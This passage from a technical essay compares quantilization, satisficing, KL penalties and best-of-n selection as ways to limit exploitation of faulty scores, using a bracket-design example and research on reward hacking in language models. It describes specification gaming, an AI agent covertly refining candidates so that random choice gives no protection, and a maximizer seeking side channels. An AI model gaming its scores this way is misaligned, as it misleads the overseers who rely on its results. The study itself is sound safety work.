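*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. For two quantities, the algorithm finds three reference policies whose expected results form a triangle containing an acceptable point. At each step it picks one action freely and adds others that bring the average back into the acceptable set, while keeping the free action as likely as possible. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in small random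 environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

The free action can be chosen using safety criteria, such as staying close to a policy learned from people doing similar tasks. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing these criteria, since that would be another form of maximization. They prefer to make better-scoring actions more likely. They also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. As with the random bracket search, random choice protects against harm only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones.

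The guarantee covers only the quantities in the model. The method can keep the probability of an event such as cracking under vibration below a set limit, but only if someone has specified the event and the model predicts it. The method also requires a known, finite environment in which no state can recur. An earlier version, *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), learned by trial and error and showed promise in bandit problems, but the group switched to planning with a known model because of difficulties with the learning algorithms. The project does not address the possibility that an agent gets others to maximize for it, so it does not answer Armstrong's argument.

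For design search, the most practical idea here may be to limit each design's score rather than the average score. In the bracket example, accepting only scores between 2.33 and 4 would exclude every loophole but only about 32 of the 9,900 sound brackets that pass. Some real loopholes score too low for an upper limit to catch. A limit could have caught the ReLU kernel with its 374-fold speedup, but not the loophole kernel that ran only 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch.

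### Thresholds fixed by need

A threshold is easiest to defend when it is based on how the design will be used. Suppose the pump puts a load of 500 newtons on the bracket and the engineer applies a safety factor of 3, so the bracket must carry 1,500 newtons. That number doesn't depend on what the search finds, so a successful search is no reason to raise it. The safety factor allows for errors in the estimated load or the simulated strength, but it doesn't address vibration.

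With random draws, the engineer can estimate the added risk before choosing a design by measuring how many conventional brackets pass. If 1,500 newtons corresponds to a score of 0, half of them pass, and the search can at most double the rate of any hidden failure. In the example, the chance of a loophole would be 0.02%. A threshold of 2.33 raises that chance to 1%, but the sound brackets that pass score 2.67 on average. The best sound bracket in a million scores a little under 5, but the extra strength has no value if the pump never needs it.

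Accepting a good-enough design saves time that can go into better tests. Simon distinguished between finding the optimum for a simplified world and finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and thought neither approach was better in general. The second has an extra advantage when the simplified model has loopholes. An engineer who needs only one adequate bracket has time to test it on a vibrating rig, which may reveal a failure that a million static simulations would miss.

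Some goals have no natural threshold. A faster GPU kernel always saves more money, just as a higher price is always better for someone selling a house. Simon worked out that the lowest price the seller should accept on a given day is the amount they could expect to get by waiting. Calculating that amount takes almost complete knowledge of the offers still to come. An engineer choosing the best threshold for a kernel would also need to know how many of the fastest candidates rely on loopholes.

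## Quantilization: sampling from the best fraction of conventional designs

When a goal has no natural threshold, the engineer can fix a fraction instead of a score. Jessica Taylor's q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by score, and designs within that fraction keep their relative probabilities. At q = 1, it imitates conventional practice with no selection. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to designs that the reference distribution can produce.

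A quantilizer differs from satisficing with random draws only in that the engineer chooses the fraction q of designs that pass and then learns the cutoff score, instead of the reverse. This matters when high scores are rarer than expected, because a score threshold set too high can remove all protection. With q = 0.01, the risk of hidden failure can rise at most 100-fold, whatever the scores are.

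### Running it on sampled designs

Nobody can rank every bracket that an engineer might draw, so the program works on a sample:

1. Draw N designs at random from the reference distribution, say 1,000.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep the top k, say 10, breaking ties at random.
4. Return one of those k, each with equal probability.

Here q is k/N, or 0.01. The limit on risk still holds when the program uses a sample. A design with probability p appears N × p times among the draws on average, and the program returns any particular draw with probability at most 1/k. It therefore returns that design with probability at most p × N/k, which is p/q. This bound holds for any N, although the lowest score among the k designs kept varies more from run to run when N is small.

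The candidates have to be drawn from the reference distribution. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to propose 100 brackets and pick at random from the best ten. If the agent checks scores along the way and keeps refining the highest-scoring design, the best ten may all be versions of the same slender bracket, in which case choosing among them at random gives no protection.

Random choice is also necessary. A rule that returns the bracket at exactly the 95th percentile picks the same bracket every time, however rare that bracket is in conventional practice. In a catalogue of one million equally likely brackets, the rule makes one of them a million times as likely to be chosen as before, and the search always fails if that bracket cracks.

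### Why harm rises at most 1/q-fold

Let p(x) be the probability of design x under the reference distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(x) the harm it does in ways that the specification omits. A quantilizer discards most designs and divides the probability of the rest by q, so for every design

Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q

If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(x) keeps the inequality. Adding up over all designs then gives

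expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference distribution

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore cause at most 10 times the expected harm of conventional practice, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If h(x) is 1 for designs that fail and 0 for the others, the same inequality limits the probability of failure.

The program doesn't need to calculate h, because the limit applies to each design rather than each kind of failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly groups quantilizers with satisficers as agent designs meant to prevent exploitation of a faulty score even when overseers can't detect bad behavior during training.

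In the bracket example, one conventional design in 10,000 is a loophole, and the loopholes outscore practically every sound bracket.

| q | Chance of returning a loophole | Average score of the sound brackets returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.40 |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% | (almost none returned) |

These risks reach the limit because every loophole lands in the top fraction. Other hidden failures would be less sensitive to q. For example, if a bad batch of steel causes one bracket in 10,000 to crack, regardless of simulated load, the quantilizer returns a cracked bracket about once in 10,000 tries at any value of q.

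### Taylor's optimality theorem

Taylor also proved that no other procedure gets a higher expected score under the same limit on harm. Suppose an engineer requires the search to keep expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution, whichever designs turn out to be harmful. One design might cause all the harm, so the search must not make any design more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. The search gets the highest expected score within that limit by raising the probability of the best-scoring design as far as allowed, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a q-quantilizer.

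A second form of the theorem guarantees a minimum expected true quality, where true quality is the score minus the harm. If the reference distribution's expected harm is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true quality is at least its expected score minus k/q. For any rival procedure, let r be the largest factor by which it multiplies the probability of a design. If all the harm comes from that design, the rival's expected harm can be as high as r × k. A quantilizer with q = 1/r has expected harm of at most r × k, and its expected score is at least as high as the rival's. Some quantilizer therefore always matches or beats the rival's guarantee, though the best setting may be q = 1, which is plain imitation.

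*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that some compromises offer much less protection than quantilization. A search that may return designs outside the reference distribution has no guarantee of limited harm, because experience with conventional designs puts no bound on the harm other designs could do. When shapes vary continuously, any rule that picks the single design with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to past designs also lacks this guarantee. Any exact shape has probability zero under the reference distribution, so its harm could be unlimited.

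The theorem makes three assumptions. The first is that harm is never negative, so a design can be worse than its score but not better. The second is that the reference distribution's expected harm is at most k. The third is that the engineer knows nothing else about the harm, so any design could be harmful, by as much as k permits.

The third assumption makes the theorem suitable for failures that nobody has specified. But engineers often know a little more, and may suspect that the highest scores are mistakes, as they are in the bracket example. A search that discards the top of the distribution as well as the bottom would then do better. Under the theorem's assumptions, discarding the top only lowers the score, because the harm could just as easily be in the middle.

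An engineer can relax the first assumption by letting k limit the average size of the scoring errors, whether overestimates or underestimates. The guarantee stays the same because in the worst case all the errors are overestimates. This version suits learned predictors, which tend to be accurate on designs like those in their training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly finds that picking a language model's highest-scoring response invites reward hacking if the scoring model is accurate only on typical responses.

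### When the specification also omits benefits

The guarantee weakens if hidden harms and hidden benefits can cancel out. In Carey's framework, true quality is the score plus an omitted part that may be positive or negative. The engineers know only that the omitted part averages at least −k under the reference distribution, because a good teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions has to demonstrate it instead. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how positive and how negative the omitted part can be.

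| Possible hidden harm | Possible hidden benefit | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | At most c | A quantilizer |
| At most c | Unlimited | Maximizing or imitation, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitation |

Even in the first case, hidden benefits lower the quantilizer's guarantee by a further c × (1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 0.01. Suppose 99% of conventional brackets damp the pump's noise, a benefit of c that the specification omits. The other 1% could then be worse than their scores by 99c without pulling the overall average below zero. If that 1% are also the highest scorers, the quantilizer samples only from them.

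If a design's hidden harm can't exceed c but its hidden benefits have no limit, a maximizer can guarantee the top score minus c. A quantilizer might lose c on every design it keeps, while large hidden benefits on the discarded designs offset that loss in the average over the reference distribution. It would then lose as much as the maximizer, from a lower starting score. If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, any departure from the reference distribution makes some designs more common and others rarer. Enormous harm on the more common designs, offset by enormous benefits on the rarer ones, would leave that average unchanged and ruin the search.

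A bracket probably comes closest to the first case, because it can wreck a pump but is unlikely to produce a large unintended benefit. An AI agent with a broad task is closer to the third, because ordinary actions can cause both great harm and great unintended benefit. MIRI reports a related warning from Taylor that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

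### When a hundredfold increase is too much

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. Whether that is safe enough depends on how much harm a rotten one would do. Suppose a cracked bracket would drop the pump onto a chemical line and do $10 million of damage. Conventional practice, with one loophole in 10,000, has an expected loss of $1,000 per bracket. At q = 0.01 the expected loss is $100,000, which is likely more than any extra strength in a bracket is worth. To keep the expected loss at $2,000, the engineer would have to set q at 0.5 and accept an average score of about 0.8.

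The limit is also only a ratio, so the risk it allows depends on the failure rate of conventional designs, which may be too low to measure. If 3,000 conventional brackets have served without a failure, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer can multiply the failure rate by up to 100, so a rate of one in 1,000 could become one in ten.

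*Embedded Agency* also warns that allowing more risk seems to improve performance until a failure, which may be sudden. The bracket table shows this pattern. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average score of the sound brackets from 2.67 to 3.40, but one run in ten then produces a bracket that breaks.

Some tasks call for a design so unusual that a quantilizer cannot reliably find it at any safe value of q. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, considers a model that imitates people. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. Prompting it to act like an extremely capable person makes both more likely. For example, it might imitate a biologist whose valuable invention also makes it easier to engineer pandemics. Similarly, if only one conventional design in a million is good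 enough, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to return it reliably, and hidden failures could then become a million times as common as they are among conventional designs.

### When the top fraction contains few good designs

Even when a quantilizer limits harm, its usefulness depends on which designs rank highest. In the bracket example, a large q returns mostly mediocre brackets and a very small q returns mostly brackets that exploit loopholes, but intermediate values work well.

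In a worse case, designs can score well only by exploiting a loophole. No value of q helps then, because the score itself is faulty. The search for cache programs by Poudel and colleagues came close to this at the top of its range of scores, where the programs scoring 95.6 had discarded nothing.

One alternative is to sample from designs whose scores are within some margin of the highest. This avoids returning mediocre designs but is much riskier, because the margin doesn't limit how much more likely a rare design can become. If the highest score is 6 and the margin is 10%, a bracket must score at least 5.4, and more than 99.9% of the brackets that do are loopholes.

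A better remedy is to cap the score at a level that known, safe methods can reach, so that many ordinary designs tie for first place. If the bracket's score stops rising at 2.33, the best 1% of designs all tie. A quantilizer that breaks ties at random then samples from that whole 1%, even with q set to 0.0001, so the chance of a loophole stays at 1% instead of rising to almost 100%. This only works if the cap is high enough to be useful and low enough for many sound designs to reach it.

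### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer choices?

One objection is that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that can choose only log2(1/q) bits (yes-or-no choices) of its output, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 13.3 bits for q = 0.0001. If the two are equivalent, quantilization adds nothing to the old idea of restricting what an AI can output, which many alignment researchers find unsatisfying.

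In a numbered list of random draws from the reference distribution, about one draw in 100 belongs to the top 1%, so at least one of the first few hundred almost certainly does. Naming its position takes about 6.6 bits plus a small constant, so a maximizer with that many bits can do as well as a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%. Conversely, suppose a maximizer finds the best strategy it can write in n bits. If strategies are random strings of bits, that strategy turns up with a probability of roughly 1 in 2^n, so a quantilizer with q set near that value does at least as well.

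The second half depends on a reference distribution made of random strings, and a quantilizer over random strings is indeed a bad idea. Almost all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor. A quantilizer would need a very small q to get any coffee, and with a q that small, it might also select a short harmful program. But if people steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that imitates them with q = 0.25 samples from the better half of the successes, using only two bits of optimization.

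The objection is right about the amount of choice but ignores which designs the search chooses from. Singling out a failure that occurs in one conventional design in 10,000 takes 13.3 bits of choice, and singling out one that occurs in one in a trillion takes about 40. A search with 6.6 bits therefore cannot make the rarer failure likely. A maximizer with 6.6 bits has the same protection if each of its possible messages selects a fresh draw from the reference distribution, but not if the messages stand for designs listed in some other way.

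The equivalence also concerns only performance, not how the systems work inside. A powerful maximizer behind a narrow output channel might look for another way to affect the world, such as exploiting faults in its hardware, while a short program that samples, sorts and picks at random does no such planning. Neither argument covers a search that runs thousands of times, because the small amount of selection in each run can add up.

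### Carey's test in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a score that differs from true performance. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate that fraction. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

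| Game | Demonstrations | Score | True performance | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers | Trapped the ball |

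The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper-RR, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also performed substantially better than the network that imitated everyone, but those with larger fractions did not. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines on these tasks, but it clearly outperformed only the maximizers.

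Hopper-RR suited quantilization because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting by lean selected better demonstrations. The maximizer leaned until it fell, so its lean no longer indicated good hopping. A quantilizer can improve on conventional practice only if score and true quality are positively correlated within the reference distribution.

The results for Video Pinball-RR are more surprising, because it is the only one of the three games in which the omitted part can never be positive and Taylor's guarantee applies. Lowering q did not clearly raise even the score in this game, so the networks had evidently not learned to play like the best demonstrations. One likely reason is that they had too few demonstrations to learn from. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper-RR, 9 in Mountain Car-RR and 4 in Video Pinball-RR. Carey notes that the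 guarantee covers the ideal quantilizer, while the experiments used a limited sample and a network that only approximated the selected behavior.

The games therefore provide little evidence about whether the 1/q limit holds in practice. They also include a source of error that many design searches can avoid. A game-playing agent has to act in situations that no demonstration covered, so it must generalize from the demonstrations it keeps. A design program can return the exact bracket it sampled, without training a second network, so the limit applies to the output itself. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical, buildable design. That is fair for a quantilizer that chooses an agent's every action, but for finished designs the four steps above are enough, provided that someone can supply the distribution to sample from.

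## KL penalties and best-of-n selection

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any design can become. Developers of language models more often use KL penalties or best-of-n selection to stay near a reference distribution, and both methods also work for design search. Best-of-n draws n designs from the reference distribution and returns the one with the highest score.

### Measuring distance in nats

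Suppose 90% of conventional brackets have thick arms and 10% have thin arms, and a search returns each kind half the time. The search has made thin arms 5 times as likely and thick arms 0.56 times as likely. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of these density ratios, weighted by how often the search returns each kind:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

If P is the reference distribution and Q is the distribution of the search's output, KL(Q‖P) is the sum of Q(x) × ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over all designs x. It is zero only when Q and P are identical, and infinite if the search can return a design that the reference distribution never produces. A search that returned only thin-armed brackets would have a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

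A q-quantilizer makes each design it can return 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, apart from ties at the cutoff, so its KL divergence from that distribution is ln(1/q). For q = 0.01, this is 4.6 nats, equal to the 6.6 bits in the last section.

### The penalized search and its solution

A penalized search chooses Q to maximize

average score under Q − β × KL(Q‖P)

where β is the penalty weight, the number of points that each nat of divergence costs. With a very large β, the search imitates the reference distribution. As β approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer.

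The best Q multiplies each design's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by the penalty weight. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state this solution for language models. With s(x) as the score of design x, it is

Q*(x) = P(x) × e^(s(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P(x) × e^(s(x)/β) over all designs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives

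s(x) = β × ln(Q*(x)/P(x)) + β × ln Z

Putting this in place of the score turns the objective into

β × ln Z − β × KL(Q‖Q*)

The first term does not depend on Q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when Q equals Q*.

*GARDO* (2025) shows that, under this solution, the odds between any two outputs equal their odds under the reference distribution multiplied by e^(score difference/β). In the bracket example, a loophole scores 6 and an average sound bracket scores 0, so with β = 1 the penalized search multiplies the odds of the loophole over the sound bracket by e⁶, or about 403.

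The table shows the result at several penalty weights. The exponential factor shifts the normal distribution of sound scores up by 1/β without changing its spread, so the sound brackets that the search returns have an average score of 1/β. The last column gives the risk for a quantilizer whose sound brackets have the same average score.

| Penalty weight | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of sound brackets | Chance of a loophole | Chance with a matching quantilizer |
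|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.18% | 0.014% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.4% | 0.026% |
| 0.75 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 11% | 0.044% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 2 | 69% | 0.17% |

The penalized search is much riskier than the quantilizer at every level of performance. With β = 1, it makes loopholes 239 times as likely as in conventional practice and averages a score of 1. The 0.1-quantilizer makes them 10 times as likely and averages 1.76.

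The risk also climbs steeply as the penalty weight falls. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar case with one good output and many rare bad ones that the score overrates. If the bad outputs have total probability ε and score γ higher than the good one, they make up most of the output once the weight falls below γ / ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε of one in 10,000 and γ of 6, the threshold is 0.65. In the bracket example it is about 0.55, because some sound brackets have high scores too. An ordinary accuracy test would give little warning. The score is exactly right for the good output and wrong by 7 points for the bad ones, but the bad ones are so rare that its mean squared error on typical outputs is only 0.005.

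### Best-of-n selection

A penalized search is hard to run exactly because Z is a sum over every possible design, so developers usually approximate the solution by training a generator on the penalized score. Best-of-n needs no training, only reference designs and a way to score them.

Best-of-n selection also caps the density ratio. It can return a failing design only if at least one of the n draws fails, and the chance of that is at most n times the failure rate of conventional designs. The same bound holds for any design or group of designs, so none can become more than n times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap.

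Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs. Let F be the fraction of the reference distribution that scores no higher than design x, and F⁻ the fraction that scores strictly lower. If no two designs tie, best-of-n returns x with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, which is at most n × (F − F⁻). Since F − F⁻ is the reference probability of x, the formula gives the same cap of n times the reference probability.

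When individual designs are all very rare, best-of-n makes a design at percentile u of the scores (with u running from 0 to 1) about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the designs returned gives a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection from the reference distribution, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their example, the reference distribution has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n draws rarely include the same design twice, as with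 brackets whose shapes vary continuously.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proposed a variant called Best-of-Poisson that imitates the penalized solution. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one draw, and runs best-of-n with the total. A design at percentile u becomes

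(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

times as likely, which reaches its maximum of μ + 1 at the top of the ranking. The cap is thus the average number of draws. Khalaf and colleagues compared this with the penalized solution that has the same average score, and found that Best-of-Poisson uses at most 0.007 nats more.

That near-match assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which an engineer can arrange by replacing each score with its percentile. This also makes the search much safer, because a loophole with a raw score of 6 has a percentile barely above that of a sound bracket that scores 4, so a penalized search on percentiles hardly favors the loophole. Best-of-Poisson approximates this safer search, not the one in the table above.

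The next table compares the methods on the bracket example.

| Method | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of sound brackets | Chance of a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 1.76 | 0.1% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.1% |
| Best-of-Poisson, 10 draws on average | 10 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 0.1% |
| Penalized search on raw scores, β = 1 | 239 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.4% |

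The quantilizer scores highest of the three methods with a cap of 10, as Taylor's theorem requires. The ranking reverses if all three have the same KL divergence and there are no loopholes. At 1.40 nats, the penalized search would average 1.67, best-of-10 averages 1.54, and a quantilizer would average 1.28. Papers call the penalized solution optimal because it has the highest average score for a given KL divergence. Whether KL divergence is the right quantity to limit depends on how well it tracks risk.

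A compromise called soft best-of-n draws n designs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(s(x)/β). It resembles the penalized search, but it can only return one of its n draws, so the cap of n still applies. With β = 0.5 and 100 draws, the chance of a loophole is at most 1%, compared with 69% for the exact penalized solution. The same cap applies to any rule for choosing among n independent reference draws.

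The cap grows with n, though, and so can the damage from scoring errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports that best-of-n overoptimizes and proposes a chi-squared penalty as a remedy. Sriraman and Block (2026) defend the simpler method in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge a method by how often its output beats a typical reference output, rather than by the output's average quality, and assume that the score usually ranks pairs of typical outputs correctly. Under that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method. They agree that too large an n leads to reward hacking, and offer a variant that penalizes only the probability an output receives above M times its reference probability. This variant's guaranteed performance does not get worse as n grows. A quantilizer with q = 1/M has a similar advantage, because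 extra draws make its ranking more precise without raising its cap.

### Why a limit on the average is weaker than a cap

An engineer could also set a fixed KL budget, say the ln 100 nats that a 0.01-quantilizer uses. To find the worst case for a hidden failure, it is enough to know how common the failure is among conventional designs. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, review the results behind this simplification. The search raises the failure's probability most cheaply by making all the failing designs more likely by one factor and all the others less likely by another. If failures have probability p under the reference distribution, raising that to r costs

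r × ln(r/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

For the loopholes, p is 0.0001. Setting the KL divergence to ln 100 gives r = 0.57, so this limit permits a 57% chance of a loophole. The 0.01-quantilizer has the same KL divergence but a 1% chance of a loophole. The ratio between the two probabilities is larger for rarer failures.

| Failure rate among conventional designs | Highest failure rate with a KL budget of ln 100 | Highest failure rate with a density-ratio cap of 100 |
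|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 57% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 38% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a trillion | 18% | 1 in 10 billion |

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can stay small even when a search makes a failure far more likely. If a failure becomes a billion times as likely and occurs in a fifth of runs, it adds only about 4 nats to the divergence (one fifth of ln 10⁹ ≈ 21). A cap on the density ratio below a billion rules this out.

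These are worst cases, but a penalized search comes close to them when loopholes have the highest scores. At a weight of about 0.56, the penalized search on brackets uses ln 100 nats and returns a loophole nearly half the time.

A KL limit gives some protection. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves that the failure rate is at most KL/ln t + t × p, for any t above 1. The first term covers designs that have become more than t times as likely, and the second covers the rest. However, the limit must be very tight to guarantee a low risk. By the exact formula, an engineer who wants at most a 1% chance of a loophole can allow only 0.036 nats. Under that limit, no search can raise the average score of sound brackets above about 0.27, whereas the 0.01-quantilizer has the same guarantee and averages 2.67.

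*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Rényi divergences, a family of distances that connects the two kinds of limit. Each has an order α, with higher orders giving more weight to large density ratios. KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1. At α = 2, the distance is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is what a quantilizer limits.

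Distance by any of these measures is only a rough guide to how much a search exploits errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worth zero, where the score overrates the second by 1. One search moves 0.28 nats from the reference distribution, toward the first output, and the score overrates its results by 0.15 on average. Another moves 0.013 nats, toward the second output, and the score overrates its results by 0.4 on average.

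Wahi also computed two versions of a five-output example, changing which outputs the score overrates. In the first, the score overrates two rare outputs. As n increases, average true quality under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls toward 0.10. The penalized search follows a similar path, peaking at 0.67. In the second, the score overrates a poor output that already makes up half the reference distribution, and true quality falls from the start under both methods. KL anchoring had no consistent effect in the SocioHack trial, probably for the same reason.

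### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

In the bracket example, the loopholes score at most 6. If scoring errors have no practical limit, a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is tiny. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error and examines how the result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly its extreme values become rare. A tail is heavy if it eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For example, errors that exceed t with probability 1/t² have a heavy tail, while normally distributed errors have light tails.

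Their first theorem says that if scores under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, some search can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs it:

1. Pick a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of designs that score above t to c/t, for some fixed number c, and scale down the rest to make room.
3. These designs now add at least c to the average score, because each scores more than t.
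4. The cost is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is their original probability. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t rises.

Suppose that one conventional design in t² scores above t. A search that returns designs scoring above 1,000 in 1% of its runs raises the average score by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the distribution of conventional designs. If it instead returns designs scoring above a million once in 100,000 runs, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.

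Nearly all runs of this search return an ordinary design, so if true quality is light-tailed, its average is almost the same as under the reference distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases like this, where the score rises enormously but the designs are hardly better than they would be without the search.

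A heavier penalty does not fix the problem either. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite at every penalty weight, so the penalized problem has no best solution and the search can always gain by favoring more extreme designs. In a finite catalogue a best solution exists, but it can be useless. For example, a simulator fault might give one bracket in a catalogue of a million a score of 1,000. Even with a penalty weight of 50, which would raise the average score of sound brackets by only 0.02, the search returns the faulty bracket 99.8% of the time. Best-of-10 returns it once in 100,000 runs.

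Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training with a penalty must end this way, because the searches in their theorem are one family among many that score well, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They do expect little gain in true quality if developers hold the KL divergence fixed, as some do by adjusting the penalty weight during training. Once the average score is large, the search can raise it more by making its exploits more extreme than by improving ordinary outputs.

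### When the penalty works

More encouragingly, they also prove that if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then average true quality rises without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero. For example, if both are normal with standard deviation 1, a search with penalty weight β raises average true quality and average error by 1/β each, so half of the average gain in score comes from true quality, however small β is.

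Independence is a strong condition, and the bracket example violates it because every overrated bracket also breaks. Kwa and colleagues show that a weaker condition, that errors average zero at every level of true quality, is not enough. In their counterexample, scores are noisy for designs of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and exact for all others. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from lucky middling designs, so the true quality of the selected designs never rises much above 1. Such noise could easily arise in practice, for instance if engineers test their most promising designs more carefully than the rest.

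### Selecting for a high score has the same weakness

Kwa and colleagues also studied a form of satisficing that draws at random from all designs scoring above a threshold. The results for extreme thresholds mirror those for KL penalties. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, then as the threshold rises, the average true quality of the accepted designs falls back to the average for all designs. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

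As a simplified example, suppose the simulator gives one bracket in 1,000 an absurdly high score regardless of its quality and scores the others exactly. Suppose also that the true quality of the others is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The accepted brackets have an average true quality of 1.52 at a threshold of 1 and 2.27 at a threshold of 2. The average falls to 1.88 at a threshold of 3, because over 40% of the accepted brackets have erroneous scores, and to 0.13 at a threshold of 4.

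These results apply to quantilizers too, since lowering q amounts to raising the threshold. The cap on the density ratio still limits the harm but doesn't guarantee any improvement. An engineer who sets q too low may take on more risk for designs that are no better than average.

### Measurements on language models

To find out whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a language model's output. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, where the evidence was ambiguous.

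Random samples reveal little about extremes, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. The chat model was very unlikely to write this string, so a system that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Heavy tails would allow much larger gains with much less divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

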